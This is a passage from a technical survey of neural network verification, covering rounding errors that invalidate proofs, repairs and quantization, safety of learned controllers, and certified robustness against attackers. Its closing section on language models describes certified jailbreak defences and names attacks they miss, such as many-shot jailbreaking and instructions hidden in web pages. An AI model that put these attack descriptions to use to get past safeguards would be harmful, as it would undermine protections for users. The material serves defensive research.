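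Calculating with exact fractions avoids rounding but is slow. Murray describes an earlier certifier that does this and has formally verified code. One of its preparatory calculations takes tens of hours for a CIFAR-10 network. Murray does the same calculation in about 20 seconds by using double precision and tracking the rounding error, and the resulting bound is still valid.

### Differences between the verifier and the program

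A verifier that makes no numerical errors may still analyse a different computation from the one the program performs. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) therefore distinguish theoretical soundness (correct bounds on the exact output) from practical soundness (correct bounds on the deployed program's output). They prove that interval arithmetic can be theoretically sound without being practically sound.

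Slides by Continental (2026) illustrate this with a sum in double precision, which cannot store 2⁵³ + 1:

| Order of additions | Result in the program | Interval bounds |
|---|---|---|
| (2⁵³ + 1) + 1 | 2⁵³ | 2⁵³ to 2⁵³ + 4 |
| (1 + 1) + 2⁵³ | 2⁵³ + 2 | exactly 2⁵³ + 2 |

The exact sum is 2⁵³ + 2, and both intervals contain it. But a verifier that adds in the second order rules out 2⁵³, the output of a program that adds in the first order. This can't happen if the verifier and the program use the same order and precision, because rounding to the nearest number never gives a result below rounding down or above rounding up. A difference in precision has the same effect. For 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, a verifier working in double precision gets exactly 1, while a single-precision program returns 0.

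Szász and colleagues then tested several verifiers on networks they had built to behave differently in different computing environments, for example when the order of additions or the precision changes. Every verifier missed at least some behaviour that the networks could show in another environment.

The experiment proves that none of these verifiers guarantees practical soundness. It doesn't measure how often ordinary networks are affected, since nobody would accidentally build the kind of network it tested. The result matters most to someone who verifies a network from an untrusted supplier and then runs it on different hardware.

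Murray obtained a similar result by altering the weights of three image classifiers to make their rounding errors about a million times larger. The networks lost less than two percentage points of accuracy, and the certifier that uses exact fractions did not detect the change. A search then found 24, 204 and 370 certified test images in the three networks for which the program classified another image within the certified distance differently.

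### Rounding in ordinary networks

In a network that nobody has tampered with, rounding errors are usually tiny and matter only very close to a decision boundary. Jia and Rinard had to create such cases by darkening test images until MIPVerify could only just prove that the label was stable, then searching the region for an input where rounding changed the decision. They tested 64 images with five implementations of the same convolution layers in the PyTorch library and found such an input in 82 of the 320 cases. The count ranged from 8 to 32 out of 64 depending on the implementation, and was highest for a fast method known to round more.

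CROWN, an incomplete verifier, did better on these images because its looser bounds happened to leave a safety margin. It proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original handwritten digits but for none of the darkened ones. However, Jia and Rinard built a network that misled CROWN too.

Murray searched for false certificates in three ordinary classifiers and found them only for distances between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. The search found none for any test image at the distances researchers normally certify for these networks, which are 0.141 to 0.3. Rounding is therefore unlikely to invalidate a typical robustness proof for an ordinary single-precision network. But a verifier that assumes real arithmetic doesn't check how large the rounding errors are, so this conclusion comes from experience with similar networks rather than from the proof.

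### Repairs that stop exactly at the limit

A repair that makes the smallest possible change is much more vulnerable to rounding error, because it always meets at least one requirement with equality. If it satisfied every requirement with room to spare, the tool could shrink the change a little and still satisfy them all. In an image classifier, this usually means that two classes have equal scores at some point in the region, and any rounding error there can make the network choose the wrong class.

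The interval repair by Sotoudeh and Thakur shows how little room can be left. The network −ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1) had to stay between −0.8 and −0.4 for every x from 0.5 to 1.5, and the only solution was to lower the first unit's weight to exactly 0.8. Binary formats can't store 0.8, just as a finite decimal can't express 1/3. These are the two nearest numbers in single precision:

- With 0.800000012, the output at x = 1 is −0.800000012, which is below the lower limit.
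- With 0.799999952, the output at x = 0.5 is −0.399999976, which is above the upper limit.

So no storable weight satisfies the property, even though the proof for the weight 0.8 is correct. A test in single precision might not reveal the violation, because the program would also round the limit of −0.8 to −0.800000012.

The linear program's solver also introduces error. PRDNN's theorem assumes that the solution satisfies every constraint, but Gurobi, the solver used in the experiments, accepts violations of up to one millionth by default. Searching only among weights that can be stored exactly would avoid the rounding step, but *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* treats that search as a different problem with its own complexity.

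A simpler solution is to repair the network for a stricter property. Suppose we want a margin of 0.01 on each side, so the output must lie between −0.79 and −0.41. Changing the weight alone no longer works, because it would have to be at least 0.82 and at most 0.79. If the tool may also change the unit's bias, the smallest repair is a weight of 0.76 and a bias of 0.03:

| | Without a margin | With a margin of 0.01 |
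|---|---|---|
| First unit | 0.8x | 0.76x + 0.03 |
| Output at x = 0.5 | −0.40 | −0.41 |
| Output at x = 1 | −0.80 | −0.79 |
| Output at x = 1.5 | −0.70 | −0.67 |
| Total change to the parameters | 0.20 | 0.27 |

In single precision, storing the two parameters and computing the output introduce a total error of at most about 0.0000002 on this interval. In half precision, a 16-bit format, the error is at most about 0.0016. Both are well below 0.01, so the original property holds in either format.

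The margin also allows some compression. Rounding the weight and bias to the nearest multiples of 1/128 changes each by at most 1/256, which moves the output by at most (1.5 + 1)/256, or about 0.0098. The property still narrowly holds. Rounding to multiples of 1/16 turns 0.76 into 0.75 and 0.03 into 0. The output at x = 0.5 is then −0.375, which clearly violates the property.

For larger networks, engineers need a program to calculate the effect of compression. *Guaranteed Quantization Error Computation for Neural Network Model Compression* (2023) bounds the difference between the outputs of the original and compressed networks over a whole input region. If the repaired network satisfies the property by a margin larger than this bound, the compressed network satisfies it too.

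Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2025), in *Quantization with Guaranteed Floating-Point Neural Network Classifications*, present a method that guarantees the compressed network chooses the same class as the original. The method reduces computation by a factor of 3.8 on average. Keeping the class the same preserves a local robustness guarantee, which concerns only the class, but may not preserve a property of the scores. Murray notes that comparisons of this kind assume real arithmetic for both networks, so the margin still has to cover ordinary rounding errors.

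### Certificates that include rounding errors

A margin provides a guarantee only if it is provably larger than the rounding error. Jia and Rinard warn against verifying a slightly larger region, such as 0.1 instead of 0.09999, and hoping that the difference is enough. In an unusual network, the rounding error could be much larger than that difference.

Murray's certifier calculates how large the margin must be. It starts from a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast the correct class's lead over another class can change. If the input moves by a Euclidean distance of at most ε, the lead changes by at most L·ε in real arithmetic. The program's computed lead must therefore satisfy

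lead > L·ε + E₁ + E₂,

where E₁ limits the rounding error at the original input and E₂ limits it at every other input within the distance ε. The certificate needs both because the program rounds separately at each input. A larger L could not replace them, since rounding can change the output by a fixed amount even if two inputs are almost identical.

The error limits build up layer by layer. When a program adds n products, the rounding error is at most (1 + u)ⁿ − 1 times the sum of their absolute values, where u is 2⁻²⁴ in single precision. For the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, the limit is about 0.02% of that sum. It holds for any order of addition, so the certificate does not depend on the order the library uses.

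The table shows certified accuracy, in percent, for single-precision networks. The last column also uses measurements from running the same network in double precision before deployment.

| | Real arithmetic assumed | Rounding included | With measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 95.40 | 95.17 | 95.31 |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 79.54 | 78.47 | 79.08 |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95 | 16.96 | 27.52 |

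The loss is small for the first two networks but large for CIFAR-10, because the error limits grow with the size of the input vector and CIFAR-10 inputs are very large compared with the certified distance of 0.141. A handwriting classifier with the same architecture lost less than one point.

Accounting for rounding error did not reduce certified accuracy in double precision, but Murray could not certify any images in half precision. With half precision, the formula above would allow a relative error of about 350% in the first layer of the CIFAR-10 network.

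GPUPoly, an older verifier that accounts for rounding, fell from 41.26% to 3.00% on the same CIFAR-10 network, even though Murray favoured it in this comparison by leaving out some of its rounding error and giving it smaller regions. Murray's certifier also rejected all the known false certificates, including those for the altered networks.

These certificates assume that every operation rounds to the nearest number and that the activation function introduces no rounding, which is true of ReLU but not of tanh. The certifier itself checks that no number grows too large for the format. Murray's theory currently covers fully connected networks and excludes merged operations and hardware-specific routines. The experiments ran the networks through a simple program that performs one operation at a time, because TensorFlow, another common library, replaces extremely small single-precision numbers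 with zero. A proof assistant checked the theorems, but not the Python program that applies them. An engineer who deploys the network on a graphics processor would still have to show that the processor's software meets the assumptions.

### Making the program match the proof

Another approach is to fix the precision and order of every operation in the deployed program so the verifier can model exactly that computation. Libraries with reproducible operations exist, but *TAO* reports that they slow programs down and require considerable engineering.

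Verifying the program's source code would be more direct. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 C programs, ranging from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. On average, the verifiers gave a correct answer for 11% of the programs and an incorrect one for 3%. They could not reliably check more than one layer at a time. The Continental slides announce two verifiers, FPSoundIBP and FPSoundSymbolic, designed to handle different orders of addition.

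In fixed-point arithmetic, the order of additions doesn't affect the sum unless a result exceeds the largest storable value, because every number is stored as a whole multiple of a fixed step and adding whole numbers is exact. The proof must then be about the fixed-point network. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020) treats the real-valued, single-precision and fixed-point versions of a network as different functions, so a proof about one doesn't automatically apply to the others.

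Jia and Rinard describe how floating-point hardware could achieve the same exactness. If every input to a layer and every weight is a multiple of 1/128, the exact sum of their products is a multiple of 1/16,384. If the rounding error in the computed sum is less than half that step, rounding the sum to the nearest multiple recovers the exact result.

For networks with few inputs, engineers can avoid modelling the arithmetic. *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (2021) rounds each input to a limited set of values and runs the deployed implementation on every combination. With 100 values for each of its five inputs, an ACAS Xu network would need 10 billion runs, or just under three hours at a million runs per second. This gives a proof for the deployed program, provided that the program rounds its inputs the same way and always gives the same output for the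 same input. For a 784-pixel image of a digit, even two brightness levels per pixel would give far too many combinations to run.

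## Whether the proven property covers the danger in use

A proof can be correct, and still hold despite rounding in the deployed program, without ruling out the accident that engineers worry about. The region may leave out inputs that occur in practice, or the property may allow harmful outputs. In a control system, each output also affects the next input, so a series of outputs that each satisfy the property can still lead to a collision.

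### Regions that miss real inputs

Most image specifications use small balls around known images because nobody can write down the set of all reasonable images. *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks* (2019) gives this reason for settling for balls around test images of handwritten digits.

Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) found in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* that such balls around the training images of MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, covered 0% of the test images. Two people's handwritten 1s can differ completely at some pixels, while an adversarial example may differ from a training image by only 0.2 per pixel. A ball large enough to include another person's 1 would therefore also contain misclassified images.

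Geng and colleagues defined regions by the network's hidden units instead. For each digit, they listed the units that are active for nearly all of its training images and those that are inactive for nearly all of them. The region contains every input that produces this pattern. They then used a verifier to try to prove that the network labels all of these inputs correctly. Verified patterns covered up to 84% of the test images.

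However, these regions can include images of other digits. The pattern common to all training 0s fits 967 of the 980 test 0s, but also 20 images of other digits. Adding the units that behave alike for 99% of the 0s narrows the pattern to 775 test 0s and one image of another digit. If a verifier proves that every input with this narrower pattern is labelled 0, it also proves that the network misclassifies that one image. A repair that changes the weights can also change which inputs produce the pattern.

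### Properties that allow the harm

A robustness certificate can hold for a wrong label. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out that certifying correctness would require knowing the true answer at the time of use, and that no current method comes close to providing it. Engineers can measure correctness on labelled test images, but for a new image the certificate tells them only that the network gives similar images the same label.

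Property 3 of the ACAS Xu networks only rules out "clear of conflict" for a fast intruder straight ahead, so a turn in either direction satisfies it. But when the aircraft are a second or less from meeting, even a strong turn, at 3 degrees per second, moves the drone sideways by only about 20 feet. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) defines a near mid-air collision as a separation of less than 500 feet. A network can therefore satisfy the property in situations where no advisory can prevent a near mid-air collision.

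### Safe steps that lead to a collision

Consider a car driving towards a wall at 6 metres per second. Once a second, a network reads the distance and speed and decides whether to brake. The state then changes as follows:

new distance = distance − speed

new speed = speed − 2 if the car brakes, but never below 0

Suppose a verifier has proved that the network brakes whenever the wall is at most 10 metres away. The table compares this network with one that begins braking 18 metres from the wall, for a car that starts 19 to 21 metres away.

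| Time | Brakes from 10 m | Brakes from 18 m |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 19 to 21 m, speed 6 | 19 to 21 m, speed 6 |
| 1 s | 13 to 15 m, speed 6 | 13 to 15 m, speed 6 |
| 2 s | 7 to 9 m, speed 6 | 7 to 9 m, speed 4 |
| 3 s | 1 to 3 m, speed 4 | 3 to 5 m, speed 2 |
| 4 s | collision | 1 to 3 m, stopped |

The first network satisfies its property, but the car still hits the wall because it needs 6 + 4 + 2 = 12 metres to stop. Checking that no action leads directly to a collision wouldn't help either, because that check finds nothing wrong until 3 seconds have passed, when it is too late to brake. The network makes its mistake at 1 second, when the car is 13 to 15 metres from the wall and can still stop.

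### Reachable sets and barrier certificates

Each row of the table gives a reachable set, which contains every state the system can be in after that many steps. If no reachable set contains an unsafe state, the system is safe for every step the program has computed. In the right-hand column the car has stopped, so the set no longer changes and the proof covers all later times too.

For real controllers, programs usually can't compute these sets exactly, so they enclose the sets in boxes or other simple shapes, much as bound propagation does for a network's outputs. If the shapes avoid all unsafe states, the proof is valid. If a shape includes an unsafe state, the system may be unsafe or the shape may be too large.

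A barrier certificate avoids following the system step by step. It is a function B of the state that satisfies three conditions:

- B is at most 0 at every starting state.
- B is positive at every unsafe state.
- If B is at most 0 now, it is at most 0 after the next step.

B then stays at or below 0, so the system never reaches an unsafe state. For the car, B = v(v + 2)/4 − d meets all three conditions, where v is the speed (6, 4, 2 or 0), d is the distance to the wall, and v(v + 2)/4 is the stopping distance. At the start, B lies between −9 and −7. Behind the wall, d is negative, so B is positive. Braking leaves B unchanged. One second without braking adds at most 6 to B, but the second network skips braking only at more than 18 metres, where B is below −6, so B stays below 0.

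The first network violates the third condition. At 14 metres and full speed, B is −2, but the network doesn't brake, and a second later B is 4.

### Collisions with the ACAS Xu networks

Bak and Tran tested whether the ACAS Xu networks keep aircraft apart over a whole encounter. They assumed perfect sensors, drones that follow advisories immediately, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. Starting from every near collision, they worked backwards one second at a time to see whether the encounter could have begun outside the system's range of 60,760 feet. To make the search finite, they rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid before passing them to the networks.

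The search usually found a collision course within a minute, and the original networks, without the rounding, failed on the same encounters. In one encounter, a faster intruder comes from behind while the drone is already moving out of the intruder's path. The system commands a turn that brings the drone back into that path.

Bak and Tran also ran batches of 1.5 million random simulations, the same number as in an earlier evaluation of the system's collision risk. With both aircraft at the same altitude, a batch contained 17 near collisions on average. When the aircraft started at different altitudes and converged, the average was 0.07, so most batches contained none. The drone flew no faster than 343 feet per second in the simulated converging near collisions, but the backward search found one in which it flew at 964 feet per second.

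The search took about 32 minutes to prove the system safe for drones that fly at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, but only for the version that rounds its inputs to the grid. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) had already verified two simplified systems inspired by early versions of the ACAS X family, so proofs over whole encounters are possible, at least under idealised assumptions.

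### ReachECO: repairing an earlier decision

The repair tools in the earlier sections correct a network's output for given inputs. But a controller may need a correction several steps before the failure, at an input where nothing seems wrong. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) introduces ReachECO, which uses failed reachability analysis to find that input.

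ReachECO works on controllers that divide the state space into finitely many cells and choose one action per cell. It computes reachable sets until one leads to an unsafe state, then searches for another action that avoids the failure. If none exists, it goes back a step and searches for an action that keeps the system safe for one step longer.

For the first car, ReachECO would find no solution at 1 to 3 metres, and at 7 to 9 metres the car already brakes. At 13 to 15 metres, changing "don't brake" to "brake" prevents the collision. If the repair changes only the cells for 13 to 15 metres, the car is safe from every start between 19 and 21 metres. A car that starts at 22 metres would still crash, because it doesn't brake at 16 metres and starts to brake only at 10.

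Different failures may require different actions in the same cell, so ReachECO passes all the requirements to a solver, which searches for one action per cell that satisfies them together. If the solver finds none, ReachECO goes back further. The finished patch changes only the selected cells.

Kresse and colleagues prove that a controller returned by ReachECO avoids all unsafe states for a chosen number of steps, or forever if the reachable sets stop growing. The proof assumes the equations of motion are right and the boxes contain every possible trajectory. ReachECO can return "unknown" even when a safe controller exists, because the boxes may be too large or the search may not have tried the necessary action.

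| Task | Controllers certified | Time | Changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following another car | 5 of 5 | 19 s on average | 12.6% of cells on average |
| Docking a spacecraft | 3 of 3 | 15 to 65 minutes | 0, 5 and 3,309 cells |
| Steering around obstacles | 1 of 1 | 42 s | 39 cells |

In the first task, Kresse and colleagues also fine-tuned controllers for 200,000 more steps with a method that gives no proof. None of these controllers reached 100% safety, even in simulation.

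Before its repair, the steering controller completed 1,000 simulated runs without a collision, but verification reported a possible collision after three steps. Kresse and colleagues don't know whether the simulations missed a rare failure or the boxes were too large. One docking controller passed verification without any change. It failed in 4.4% of simulated runs that began 130 metres from the docking point but in none that began in the certified starting region, so the failures don't contradict the proof.

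All three tasks have few state variables, and Kresse and colleagues name larger systems as the most important remaining challenge.

### New obstacles after deployment

A barrier certificate becomes invalid if a new obstacle appears, since B may not be positive there. Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, keep the old controller and certificate everywhere except in a box around the obstacle. Inside the box, they proceed in up to three stages:

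1. They keep an existing controller and adapt the last layer of an existing certificate, which is itself a neural network. This is a linear program, as in PRDNN.
2. If that fails, they adjust the controller as well.
3. If that fails too, they retrain both, but only for the box.

They check the certificate's conditions on a grid, with a margin large enough to cover the states between grid points. A final check ensures that B also stays at or below 0 when the system enters or leaves the box.

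The method was tested on four small control problems, with five obstacles added one after another. The table gives times in seconds for the first and third obstacles.

| Problem | Retraining everything, first obstacle | Local repair, first obstacle | Local repair, third obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 1,516 | 68 | 14 |
| B2 | 1,310 | 50 | 11 |
| Mountain Car | 1,114 | 322 | 29 |
| Pendulum | failed | 932 | 86 |

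From the second obstacle on, retraining everything did not finish within two hours on any of the four problems, while local repair always succeeded. The paper reports that local repair was 17.3 times as fast on average where retraining worked, but that average covers only three cases, with ratios of about 22, 26 and 3.5. The first repair for the pendulum took more than 15 minutes, which is too slow for a robot that has to keep moving.

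The success and speed of repair depend heavily on the size of the box. Lv and colleagues varied the margin around the third obstacle on Mountain Car and the pendulum. At 0.8 and 1.0 times the default margin, the first stage succeeded within 15 seconds. At 0.6 times the default, repair failed on both problems, probably because the controller had too little room to change course. The paper calls these cases infeasible, but its table records them as timeouts, so they don't prove that no certificate exists. At 1.4 times the default, the method had to retrain inside the box, which took 403 and 863 seconds.

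After five obstacles, the controllers' average reward was 16.2% lower than the original controller's. The safety proof also relies on knowing exactly where the obstacle is and how the system moves. Lv and colleagues don't model errors in either, but they suggest enlarging the unsafe region if engineers know how large the errors can be.

### Certificates and attackers

An attacker can deliberately choose inputs outside the proven region. In *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, Cullen and colleagues (2025) argue that certified robustness is not ready for real security problems, mainly because a certificate doesn't distinguish clean inputs from attacked ones.

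Suppose a classifier with one input returns "stop" below 0.5 and "go" above it. A clean input of 0.3 gets the label "stop" with a certified radius of 0.2. An attacker changes the input to 0.9, and the classifier returns "go" with a certified radius of 0.4. Both certificates are correct, but the user sees only the second, which looks more trustworthy than the first because its radius is larger.

Certificates may also help attackers choose targets, since a small radius marks an input that might be easy to attack. They also shorten the search, because an attacker who knows the radius is 0.2 can skip all smaller changes. In an earlier paper, Cullen, Liu and colleagues built an attack that uses this idea. It found the smallest successful change 74% more often than comparable attacks and reduced the median size of the change by more than 10%. The researchers conclude that publishing certificates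 can reduce security.

Cullen and colleagues also object that practitioners lack clear criteria for comparing certification methods and that the word "guaranteed" can lead users to expect more protection than the theorem gives.

The best reply to the first objection is that a certificate protects the user if the attacker's changes have a known limit. Suppose an attacker can move the input by at most 0.25, and the system accepts only inputs with a certified radius of at least 0.25. Every accepted input then has the same label as the clean input it came from, because the clean input lies inside its certified region. If the attacker moves 0.3 to 0.55, the label becomes "go", but the system rejects the input because its radius is only 0.05. The drawback is that the system also rejects the clean input 0.3, whose radius is 0.2.

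Checking every input in this way requires fast certificates. Brau and colleagues describe networks that limit how quickly the scores can change as the input changes, so a single run gives both the label and a certificate. If the limit is L and distances are Euclidean, the certified radius is the gap between the two highest scores divided by √2·L. With a gap of 1 and L = 1, the radius is about 0.71.

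Defenders of certification can also point out that a certificate at least has precisely stated limits, while tests against known attacks, as Brau and colleagues note, give no information about untested changes.

To limit how much the radius helps attackers, the system can use it without publishing it. This protects less against attackers who have the network's weights, since they can often compute the radius themselves. However, even the attack by Cullen, Liu and colleagues has to search outside the certified region.

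These replies work when something outside the network limits the attacker. A proof against patches that cover 2.4% of a traffic sign gives no guarantee against a larger sticker. Cullen and colleagues are therefore right that a certificate alone doesn't make a system secure.

### Language models

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. There is no obvious way to change a token slightly, so the Gaussian noise used in randomized smoothing can't be applied to tokens directly. Researchers instead define input regions by how many tokens an attacker may replace, or by which synonyms the attacker may substitute.

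*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) hides random parts of the prompt and certifies a number of token replacements. In the simplest version of this approach, a classifier sees 10 randomly chosen tokens from a prompt of 100 and decides whether the request is harmful. The system repeats this many times and takes a majority vote. If an attacker replaces three tokens, the chance that none of them is among the ten visible ones is

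(90 × 89 × 88)/(100 × 99 × 98) ≈ 72.7%.

The attacker can change at most 27.3% of the votes, so "harmful" keeps its majority if it originally had more than 77.3%. With seven replaced tokens, the share of votes the attacker cannot change falls to 46.7%, so even a unanimous vote no longer gives a guarantee. These settings can therefore give a guarantee for at most six replaced tokens out of 100.

*CluCERT* (2025) certifies robustness to synonym substitutions. Earlier smoothing methods disrupted the text's grammar and meaning, and their certificates did not work against attacks that preserve meaning. CluCERT keeps only variations of the text that have a consistent meaning, but it computes the certified radius on a filtered version of the text.

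*Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) also applies bound propagation to small language models related to Mamba, an architecture that reads text of any length with a fixed amount of memory. Its synonym region lets an attacker replace each word with any of up to eight similar ones. The bounds were very loose for models trained in the ordinary way.

Some small models trained for this purpose did receive useful certificates, and they kept more than 80% ordinary accuracy on one task. These certificates hold for any number of copies of a passage placed before the document, even if the attacker alters each copy differently. But the passage is fixed in advance, and an attacker would not have to repeat it. The models also retained no detectable evidence of the document after 4,096 tokens.

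All of these guarantees concern a label, but a chatbot writes its answer one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) explains that a classifier certificate applied to the tenth token assumes the first nine are unchanged, so it becomes invalid if an attacker can change any of them. Requiring the exact same answer would also be too strict, because many different answers are harmless. The paper's method instead certifies that the model won't produce a specified harmful output, including across phrases and several turns of conversation. This guarantee covers changes to the training data but not to the prompt.

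Realistic attacks on chatbots rarely replace only a few words. An attacker can rewrite the whole request, translate it, spread it over several messages or hide instructions in a web page that the model reads. Many-shot jailbreaking fills the prompt with a long series of examples in which an assistant complies with harmful requests. A guarantee for six replaced tokens or for substitutions from a list of synonyms covers none of these attacks, although it can protect a text filter against someone who swaps a few words to get past it.
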